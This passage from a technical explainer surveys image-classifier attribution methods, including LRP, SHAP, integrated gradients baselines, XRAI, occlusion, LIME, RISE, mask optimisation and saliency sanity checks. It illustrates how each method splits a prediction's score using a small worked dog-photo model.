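In the first network, the two ReLUs output 2 and 1, and their weights of 6 and −6 turn these into relevances of 12 and −6. The ears and muzzle each get half of each relevance, which is 6 − 3 = 3, and the grass gets 2. In the second network, the ReLU outputs 0, so it receives no relevance. The head's six points come from a constant, which the rule ignores, so the ears and muzzle get 0 and the grass gets all 8. The maps differ even though the two networks' scores are identical for every photograph.

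Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on these grounds, since two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that attributions that violate implementation invariance may carry information about the architecture.

Bach and colleagues also give a version of the rule that treats each unit's constant, or bias, as one of its inputs. Both networks then give 0 to the ears, 0 to the muzzle and 2 to the grass, and the remaining 6 points go to the biases. The maps agree again, but the saturation problem returns. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains why. In ReLU networks, basic LRP reduces to something like the input multiplied by its slope, with an implicit baseline of zero.

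Another problem arises when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.99, the sum is only 0.01, so a relevance of 1 turns into 500 and −499. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, but with an ε of 0.1, about 91% of this unit's relevance disappears. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1, while *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001. Other rules treat positive and negative inputs separately, and users often apply different rules to different layers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the main problem with the modified methods as the need to tune and mix rules for each dataset. An LRP map is therefore hard to interpret unless its maker also reports the rules. LRP can also pass relevance to single channels, and a later section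 describes how this is used to choose concepts.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For an image, the regions are the players and the score is the payoff. Imagine revealing hidden regions one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change in score. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n regions and v(K) as the score when only the regions in K are visible, it is

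φ(i) = sum over sets K without i of [|K|! · (n − |K| − 1)! / n!] · [v(K and i) − v(K)]

The factor in the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the regions in K come before i. The worked model has six orders. The ears add 6 points in the three orders where they come before the muzzle and nothing in the other three, so their value is 3. The muzzle's value is also 3, and the grass adds 2 in every order, so its value is 2.

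Integrated gradients gave the same shares, but the two methods can differ. If half the muzzle is hidden, the head still scores 6 points. Integrated gradients gives the ears 4 and the muzzle 2, while the Shapley values are 4.5 and 1.5. Both splits are complete and satisfy the axioms above, and Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice as somewhat subjective. However, Shapley values require scores for images with some regions visible and others blacked out. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider these less realistic than the dimmed photographs that integrated gradients uses.

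An exact calculation also requires a score for every combination of visible regions, which means more than a million scores for only 20 regions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of approximations. One of these, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of partly hidden images and fits a weighted sum of the regions to the results. It weights the images so that a fit to all combinations would give exact Shapley values. With 10 regions, an image showing one region counts 70 times as much as an image showing five, because a single region's effect shows most clearly in nearly empty and nearly full images. Even with this approximation, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a small handwritten digit pixel by pixel.

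For larger images, SHAP's Partition Explainer works with groups of pixels. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the explainer cuts the image in half along its longer side and then keeps halving the resulting rectangles. At each stage, it splits the rectangle with the largest total attribution, and it stops after a set number of model evaluations. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values in which the members of a group enter together. According to the SHAP documentation, an exact calculation with balanced groups takes time proportional to the square of the number of inputs. For the pixels of a 224 × 224 image, that square is about 2.5 billion, which is why the number of evaluations is limited.

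Grouping can change each region's share of the score. Suppose either ear alone would be enough for the full six points, and the left and right ears are separate regions. The Shapley values are then 2 for each ear, 2 for the muzzle and 2 for the grass. If the method groups the ears, the muzzle gets 3 and each ear 1.5. The muzzle now ranks above the grass, even though the photograph and the model are the same. Rectangles also ignore object outlines, so Rashid and colleagues group neighbouring pixels of similar colour instead. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) groups pixels by meaning, for example separating a phone from its background.

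Lundberg and Lee present Shapley values as the only additive attributions with three properties: completeness, no credit for missing inputs, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall. Sundararajan and Najmi show that symmetry is also needed to single out Shapley values. Crediting the regions in one fixed order, which gave the 6, 0 and 2 split above, has all three properties but isn't symmetric. Even with symmetry, the result takes the scores v(K) as given, and these depend on how a missing input is defined, which researchers have done in many ways. One definition averages the output over training examples that share the visible inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and all seven received nonzero attributions because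 of patterns in the data. When they replaced missing inputs with baseline values instead, the seven received zero.

### The baseline as a hidden choice

Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by x(i) − x′(i), so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero however much the model relies on them. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a black beetle whose centre is blank on the map while the bright background is highlighted. The problem is more serious for the skin photographs in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma and a black baseline would give a dark lesion almost no importance.

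Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline because the model usually scores it close to zero and it represents the absence of objects. There are many alternatives, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses eleven ways of removing information from an image, including average colours and shuffled pixels. The table compares some common choices for integrated gradients.

| Baseline | Pixels that get little or no attribution | Other drawback |
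|---|---|---|
| Black | Black and very dark ones | Unlike most training images |
| Blurred copy of the image | Those similar to their neighbours | Large areas of colour remain |
| One image of random noise | Those that happen to match the noise | The map changes with every draw |
| Many noise images, averaged | No particular colour | More computation, and noise is also unlike the training images |
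| Many training images, averaged | No particular colour | More computation, and shares depend on what those images contain |

A blurred lawn is still green, so the network may respond to it as fully visible grass. If it does, the blurred baseline scores 2 in the worked model, and integrated gradients divides only the remaining 6 points, giving 3 each to the ears and muzzle and 0 to the grass. This correctly explains why the sharp photograph scores higher than the blurred one, but a region filter based on it would drop the grass. Expected gradients, which averages over training images as baselines, gives an intermediate result. If half the baselines showed a lawn and none showed a dog, the grass would get 1 point.

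Experiments don't identify a single best baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) removed the highest-rated pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured how far the score fell. Noise and training-image baselines did better than most. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result partly reflects a match between the baseline and the test. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that there may be no baseline that suits every image and resembles the training data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still lists dependence on the baseline as the method's most notable limitation.

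It may be better to treat the baseline as part of the question. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no attribution, which leaves only things the applicant can influence. For tumour slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes its baseline from slides without tumours, so the map shows what distinguishes the two classes. A reader who doesn't know a map's baseline doesn't know which comparison the map explains.

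### XRAI and sums over regions

Attributions for single pixels can be unreliable even with a suitable baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested integrated gradients on artificial functions of two pixels. Each function equalled 1 when both pixels had the value 127 and took random values of at most 0.5 at the other grid points. The two pixels mattered equally around the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero. The split depended on the function's random behaviour along the line from the baseline, far from the image. Completeness still fixes the sum of the two attributions.

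XRAI therefore adds up pixel attributions over regions:

1. It divides the image into segments of similar colour at six different scales, so that segments overlap and no single division decides the result. It also widens each segment by 5 pixels to include edges.
2. It computes integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline and combines the two maps. A dark pixel is far from white and a bright pixel is far from black, so the two distances always add up to the same amount.
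3. It selects the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area, then the next highest, until the selection covers the image. The order of selection is the ranking.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared rankings by starting with a blurred photograph, sharpening the highest-ranked parts first and recording the classifier's accuracy. With the ResNet50 network, integrated gradients scored 0.527 with a black baseline, 0.579 with black and white baselines together, and 0.636 with four random baselines. Ranking edges without using the network scored 0.552. XRAI scored 0.728 and Grad-CAM 0.727. XRAI also overlapped best with outlined objects, though this shows how well it locates objects, not how faithfully it reflects what the network used.

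They justify the sums with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the probability of "cat" from almost 0 to 1, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so the dog's region should total −0.4. However, completeness applies only to the whole image, so a region's sum need not equal the effect of adding or removing that region. In the worked model, the ears have a share of 3, but adding them to an empty image raises the score by 6, and removing them from the full image changes nothing.

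Summing also lets positive and negative pixel attributions cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues see this as an advantage, because many strong attributions in irrelevant areas add up to almost nothing. But attributions in relevant areas can cancel too. If a segment contained grass that added 2 points to the "dog" score and a fence that subtracted 2, its sum would be 0, the same as for clouds that had no effect on the score. A region filter would drop the segment, although both the grass and the fence affect the score.

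Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found positive attributions at the edges of lesions and negative ones inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A single sum for each lesion would hide this pattern and could come out close to zero, whereas separate positive and negative totals would at least show that the region contained both kinds of evidence.

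## Removal maps from hiding parts of the image

A removal map shows how the score changes when parts of the image are missing. The simplest removal methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on any classifier, even one with secret weights. Covert and colleagues describe each method by three choices: how it removes a region, which output it measures, and how it turns the results into one number per region. In the worked model, changing only the third choice can reverse the ranking of the dog's head and the grass.

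### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one region at a time and records how far the score falls:

occlusion(R) = S(image) − S(image with region R replaced)

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and ran the classifier with the square at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, even though the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

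The method needs one model call for the original image and one for each position of the square. Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, notes that there would ideally be as many positions as pixels, which is 50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Larger steps reduce the number of calls. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. This gives 21 positions in each direction, so a map takes 442 calls.

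In the worked model, hiding either the ears or the muzzle leaves the score at 8, and hiding the grass lowers it to 6. The occlusion map is therefore 0 for the ears, 0 for the muzzle and 2 for the grass, the same as the gradient map. Removing a whole region doesn't solve the saturation problem if the image contains a substitute for it.

A square large enough to cover both the ears and the muzzle would lower the score by 6, so whether the head appears on the map depends on the size of the square. Nobody knows in advance which parts can replace each other, and testing every combination of parts is as impractical as it was for Shapley values. LIME and RISE therefore hide random combinations and summarise the results.

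### LIME

LIME approximates the model near one image with a weighted sum of its superpixels:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the image, greys out a random set of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on them.
3. It fits a weighted sum to the results. The weight of each superpixel is its attribution.

For a copy with z(k) = 1 where superpixel k is visible and 0 where it is grey, the weighted sum is

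g(z) = b + sum over k of w(k) · z(k)

LIME chooses the constant b and the weights w to minimise the squared errors, counting copies close to the original more heavily:

sum over copies of π(copy) · [S(copy) − g(z)]²

π(copy) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original image, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of superpixels (10 in their image examples) with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many weights to zero. They then fit the weights of those superpixels. According to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), the default settings are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, so LIME tries 1,000 of more than a quadrillion combinations of hidden and visible superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in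 2016 that explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around 10 minutes.

The worked model has only eight combinations, so LIME could try them all. If every combination counts equally, the best fit is

g = 1.5 + 3 · ears + 3 · muzzle + 2 · grass

The head now gets 6 points in total, and the three weights equal the Shapley values from the previous section. But the fit predicts 1.5 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 9.5 for the full photograph, which scores 8. It is also off by 1.5 for each of the other seven combinations, because no weighted sum can represent "ears or muzzle". It still accounts for 71% of the variance in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is highly nonlinear near the image, and suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

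The weights also depend on σ. If the three regions are equally far from grey, each hidden region reduces a copy's influence by the same factor.

| Influence of a copy, per hidden region | Ears | Muzzle | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Halved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Divided by 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Nearly zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |

LIME averages over all combinations of hidden regions when σ is very large, but when σ is very small, only the copies with one hidden region still matter, and the result is the same as occlusion. Two users who choose different values of σ could therefore get opposite rankings of the ears and grass from the same photograph and model, without either making a mistake.

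The choice of superpixels has a similar effect. If the segmentation algorithm put the ears and muzzle in one superpixel, the fit would be exact, with a constant of 0 and weights of 6 for the head and 2 for the grass. Occlusion would give the same two numbers. The algorithm doesn't use the classifier, so chance determines whether it joins two parts that can replace each other. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the segmentation crucial for this reason and examines alternatives to LIME's default algorithm, Quick-Shift. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the same choice for scanned documents.

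### RISE

RISE dispenses with superpixels and the linear fit. It covers the image with random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which that pixel is visible. With N masks M₁ to M_N, whose values range from 0 (black) to 1 (unchanged), the attribution of pixel i is

RISE(i) = [1 / (N · E[M])] · sum over n of S(image · M_n) · M_n(i)

where E[M] is the average visibility of a pixel, normally one half. Petsiuk and colleagues generate each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switch each cell on or off at random, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random number of pixels. Enlarging a small grid avoids sharp edges. It also avoids hiding pixels independently of one another, which could change the model's output in ways that have little to do with the content of the picture.

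They used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. Even with this many masks, random variation can leave noise in the background of a map, especially when the objects in a photograph differ in size.

In the worked model, if each region is visible half the time, images score 7 on average when the ears are visible, 7 when the muzzle is visible and 6.5 when the grass is visible. An irrelevant region, such as some clouds, gets 5.5, the average score of all the masked images, so zero doesn't mean "no effect" on a RISE map. Subtracting 5.5 gives 1.5 for the ears and the muzzle and 1 for the grass, half the equally weighted LIME values.

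| Method | Ears | Muzzle | Grass | Clouds | Typical model calls per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 442 |
| LIME, equal weighting | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| RISE | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4,000 to 8,000 |

A filter that keeps every region with a positive attribution would keep the clouds if it used RISE and discard the dog's head if it used occlusion.

RISE can help explain a network's mistakes. ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. They also checked whether the highest point of each map fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object, which tests localisation rather than fidelity. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the highest point fell inside the box for 87% of RISE maps of VGG16,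 compared with 80% for the best method that used the network's internals. With ResNet50, RISE reached 89% and class activation mapping 91%.

The main practical objection to all these methods is that they need more computation than a gradient map, which takes only one forward and one backward pass. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) add that removal methods for vision transformers usually hide whole patches, which makes their maps coarse. They train a second network to produce a detailed map in a single pass. Most of the computation then happens during training, but the map predicts the effects of removal rather than measuring them.

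### The replacement problem

Removing a region means replacing it with something else, so the new score reflects both the loss of the old content and the effect of the replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may confidently label "balloon" because of its shape, even though the photograph contained no balloon.

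| Replacement | What the change in score measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or average colour | The effect of putting a flat patch there | The patch has edges of its own |
| Black | The effect of putting a dark patch there | Little changes where the image is already dark |
| Random pixels | The effect of putting meaningless texture there | Photographs rarely contain such texture |
| Blur | The effect of losing fine detail | Colour and rough shape remain |
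| Generated content | The effect of swapping the region for a plausible alternative | The generator may restore the evidence |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the version with random pixels as an extension of Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred area from its surroundings. Blurring one small region at a time may therefore make every region look unimportant. In the worked model, the grass could lose its attribution this way, as it did with the blurred baseline in the previous section.

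These replacements can also produce images unlike any in the model's training data. LIME's copies are often patchworks of grey shapes, and a classifier's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs. "Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models" therefore fills the gaps with realistic content from a generative model, in both occlusion and LIME.

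A related approach averages the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the visible pixels. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The alternative is to fill the gap while ignoring the visible pixels. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not.

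Plausible replacements can make a region look unimportant because it is easy to predict from its surroundings. Suppose a generator is given the edges of the lawn and fills the gap with grass nine times out of ten. The average score is then 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 6 = 7.8, so the grass gets an attribution of only 0.2, although the model adds two points for it. This is the opposite of the error in the diabetes example, where inputs that the model did not use received credit.

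The choice of replacement depends on the purpose of the map. A crude replacement can reveal more about which pixels enter the model's calculation, as long as it doesn't create evidence of its own. Finding out how the prediction would differ in a realistic scene without the lawn requires a generator, and a check that it really removed the lawn.

### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of averaging over random masks, a method can search for one that has a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two versions of the search. The deletion game looks for the smallest area whose removal makes the score collapse. The preservation game looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high on its own. With λ as the price of each unit of area, the two searches minimise

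deletion: λ · (area hidden) + S(masked image)

preservation: λ · (area kept) − S(masked image)

In the worked model, let each region have an area of 1 and be either hidden or visible, and let λ be 2.5.

| Visible regions | Score | Deletion total | Preservation total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Ears and muzzle | 6 | 8.5 | −1 |
| Ears and grass | 8 | 10.5 | −3 |
| Ears only | 6 | 11 | **−3.5** |
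| Grass only | 2 | **7** | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |

The muzzle could replace the ears in any row. The deletion game hides the ears and muzzle together, so it finds the head that single occlusions missed. The preservation game keeps either the ears or the muzzle, which score equally well. The results also depend on λ. If λ falls below 2, the deletion game hides everything and the preservation game also keeps the grass.

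A photograph has too many possible masks to list in a table like this one, so Fong and Vedaldi let each pixel of the mask take any value between 0 and 1 and improve the mask in gradient steps, 300 by default. Saturation makes the starting point important. If the search started from the full image in the worked model, the slopes for the ears and muzzle would be zero, so nothing would push the mask to hide them. Fong and Vedaldi start with a circle in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress 99% of the score.

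An unrestricted search for a mask often exploits weaknesses of the network instead of removing evidence. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. In a photograph of a pole against the sky, it drew sharp marks in the sky and left the pole in place. Fong and Vedaldi counter this by using coarse, smooth masks, shifting them slightly at random during the search, and blurring the image instead of painting over it. They then simplified the finished masks and tested them on 5,000 images, using blur, a constant colour and noise as replacements. The probability fell quickly in all three cases, so the masks also worked with replacements that weren't used to find them.

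The mask for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" surprisingly covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon and the jar separately by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training photographs of chocolate sauce seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In 3,558 photographs from 76 classes of animals, the masks showed the eyes as more important than the feet, on average, in every class. The difference was large for tigers but small for bison.

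SEAMS is a recent version of the preservation game, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced. It keeps the selected pixels and fills the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

average of [output(mixed image) − output(original)]² + λ · α

where α is an upper limit on the average visibility of the pixels, which the search adjusts too. The output can be a class probability or a vector inside the network, so the same method can look for the pixels that preserve either one. On a photograph of a sundae, a vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 47% and "chocolate sauce" 44%. The SEAMS mask for the first class selected the white scoop and the mask for the second selected the brown sauce. In the main benchmark, each image took 6,000 forward and backward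 passes, or about 49 seconds on one graphics card.

To test how well the selected pixels alone preserve the prediction, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolating between them. With the transformer ViT-B/16, the average probability of the original class was 74% for SEAMS and 56% for the next best method. But a control with a smaller transformer suggests that much of this was due to the interpolation. In that control, SEAMS masks retained 59%, while 10% of pixels scattered at random retained 52%, because interpolating between evenly spread pixels restores much of the picture.

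Whether the selected pixels are enough to support a prediction also depends on what replaces the rest of the image. On ten photographs, SEAMS masks for the smaller transformer kept less than 2% of the image on average. The average probability was 93% when the background was blurred and 68% when it was grey. For one spaniel, it fell from 93% to 34%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the selected pixels as sufficient only together with the filling around them.

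### Sufficient and necessary regions

A sufficient region preserves the prediction when everything else is replaced. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would also do so. A necessary region is one whose removal alone destroys the prediction. Both definitions need a threshold for what counts as preserving the prediction, and changing it can change the answer:

| Score required | Minimal sufficient regions | Necessary regions |
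|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ears alone, or muzzle alone | None |
| 7 | Ears with grass, or muzzle with grass | Grass |

At a threshold of 6, the photograph has two complete explanations that share no pixels. A map that highlights the ears is correct, and so is one that highlights the muzzle, but someone who sees only the first may wrongly expect the prediction to fail when the ears are covered. Occlusion shows that neither part is necessary, but it doesn't show that either would be sufficient.

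Averaging the two explanations into one map hides the fact that they are alternatives. A model with the score 3 · ears + 3 · muzzle + 2 · grass would get the same LIME weights of 3, 3 and 2, even though it responds differently when the ears are covered. In that model, the ears alone give a score of 3 instead of 6, and covering them always lowers the score by 3.

SEAMS has this problem on real photographs. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, its mask tends to select only one or a few of them, because they are enough for the prediction. Trędowicz and colleagues consider this correct for a method that looks for sufficient pixels, but it also means that an unselected strawberry may be just as good evidence as a selected one.

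It also complicates comparisons between networks. The area shared by SEAMS masks for a transformer and a convolutional network was about 13% of the area that either covered, compared with roughly 60% for repeated runs on the same network. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. But when they tested the transformer's masks on the convolutional network, the top 10% of pixels still retained 54% of the class probability, against 44% for randomly scattered pixels. Several regions may each support a network's prediction, including some that the search found only for the other network.

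### How many explanations an image has

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for minimal sufficient regions. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, blacked out all but a few, and called the remaining patches sufficient if the VGG network's probability for the original class stayed at 90% or more of its value for the full image.

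They used a beam search, which extends several candidate regions at once. The widest version starts from the 15 patches that rank highest on an ordinary saliency map. It tries adding other high-ranking patches to each candidate, keeps the 15 combinations with the highest probability and repeats this until the combinations pass the threshold. The search found a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, or 20% of the image, in about 80% of the photographs. Taking patches in the order given by Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method that combines optimised masks with integrated gradients, found one in only about 50%. The search succeeds more often because it tests patches together, while a saliency map ranks them individually.

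Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per photograph if the regions may share no patches, and 4.51 if they may share one. Their breakdown by number of regions doesn't match these averages. In the stricter case, 79% of photographs had one region, 15% had two and 3% had three or four, which suggests an average closer to 1.2. The breakdown does support the weaker claim that at least 18% of photographs had more than one sufficient region in the stricter case, and at least 31% did if regions could share a patch. The search may have missed some regions, since it follows a saliency map and tries only a small fraction of the combinations.

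The count also depends on what replaces the hidden patches. When Shitole and colleagues blurred them instead of blacking them out, small regions were enough for more photographs. They suspect that the edges of the black patches lowered the network's confidence.

Structured attention graphs show several explanations at once. Each graph starts from up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region are versions of it with one patch removed, labelled with the resulting probability, and below those are versions with more patches removed. A reader can see that either of two regions is enough, and which patches each depends on.

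Shitole and colleagues tested whether these graphs help people predict a network's behaviour. Sixty engineering students each answered ten questions about which of two partly covered versions of a photograph the network would classify more confidently. Students who saw a Grad-CAM map averaged 5.3 correct answers, those with an I-GOS map 5.4 and those with a graph 8.6, compared with 5 expected from guessing. Students with a graph were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while the other two groups were about equally confident in both cases. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, so the two heat maps did not help on this task.

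The questions favoured the graphs, which display the effects of covering patches, and the students took longer to read them. Still, the result shows that people learn little from a single heat map about how the network would respond if part of the image were missing, though many readers would expect to learn this from it.

### Sufficient pixels that mean nothing to people

Shitole and colleagues' sufficient regions are made of patches large enough to contain part of a beak or a wing. Smaller units can give stranger results. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient sets of individual pixels. Their method repeatedly hides the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, until all are hidden. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence passes a threshold.

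On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, networks remained confident with 95% of the image hidden. People could not recognise the object from the remaining pixels, about 50 scattered across the image. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in a pattern that makes no sense to a person. The remaining pixels keep their original values, whereas in an adversarial example someone alters the image to mislead the network.

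Testing every remaining pixel at each step takes about 525,000 model calls for an image of this size and more than a billion for one of 224 by 224 pixels. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to choose batches of pixels to hide. Many of the pixels that were sufficient for the model's prediction lay near the borders of the photographs, away from the main object.

One explanation is that the networks behave erratically on nearly empty images, which would make this another case of the replacement problem. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these networks also classified test images reduced in a similar way with high accuracy. The selected pixels therefore contain information about the class, at least within the dataset. But some of that information may come from the positions of the pixels, because a trained network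 chose which ones to keep.

Fong and Vedaldi made their masks smooth to prevent the search from exploiting quirks of the network, and the swirls on the cup are a good reason to do so. But smooth masks cannot show a pattern of scattered pixels. If a network relies on one, the masks hide this and show a tidier region that a person can recognise. A region filter has the same problem, because it can only provide concepts for regions where people would find something to name.

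## Tests of whether a map depends on the model and stays stable

An explanation of a trained model has to depend on what the model learned. Replacing the learned weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to tell a dog from a bicycle, so a map that looks the same before and after cannot have shown how the trained network told them apart. The same applies to a network trained on shuffled labels, which have no connection to the pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built tests on this premise in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tests work even though nobody knows what a correct map would look like.

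### Randomising weights and labels

Cascading randomisation starts at the class scores and works back towards the pixels, randomising one more layer at each step until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation changes only one layer and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues applied both to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier they divided into 17 blocks, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

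They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in four ways. Two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the attributions and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares patterns in small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. Identical maps score 1 on all four, and unrelated random maps score close to 0.

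Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, so those methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these two methods' maps identical when early layers were random. In its own tests, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after the last layer was randomised, so it still fails for the later layers, which decide between the classes.

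Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, as did gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For example, if random weights of −6 and −2 replaced 6 and 2 in the worked model, integrated gradients would change from (3, 3, 2) to (−3, −3, −2). A display without signs would look the same, although every feature of the dog would now count against "dog".

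Part of the outline comes from the image itself, because with a black baseline both methods leave a black background blank whatever the slopes are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of slopes, the input's structure still dominated the result.

For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained small networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, the networks were no more accurate than random guessing. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. The digit also remained visible in integrated gradients maps, which an analyst could have mistaken for a genuine explanation.

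### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output for three photographs was strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network. It slides one 3 by 3 grid of weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's slope then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout the inside of a uniform area, so all the slopes there are equal. At an edge the pattern changes, and so do the slopes. Even random weights can therefore produce a map with visible edges. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

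A map that traces the outline of a dog is thus weak evidence that the network used the dog's shape, however plausible it looks.

### Why some backward passes lose the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when a simple convolutional network has random weights and enough channels. The ReLU blocks every filter that responds negatively to a patch of the image, so the remaining filters all partly match the patch's pattern. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals during the backward pass, so it adds these filters together without subtracting any.

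Suppose a patch has two pixels with values 1 and 0, and the grids that respond to it are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Their sum is (2.4, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. The true gradient would add some grids and subtract others. With random weights and many grids, these largely cancel and leave noise.

The patches must be small. For a colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels, about a thousand grids are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network has no patches, so it would have to match the whole image at once. Nie and colleagues tested one with 70,000 hidden units, and it still produced a worse map than a convolutional network with 64 channels. Deconvolution produces only noise in the simplest random network, but it also recovers the image once the network includes max pooling.

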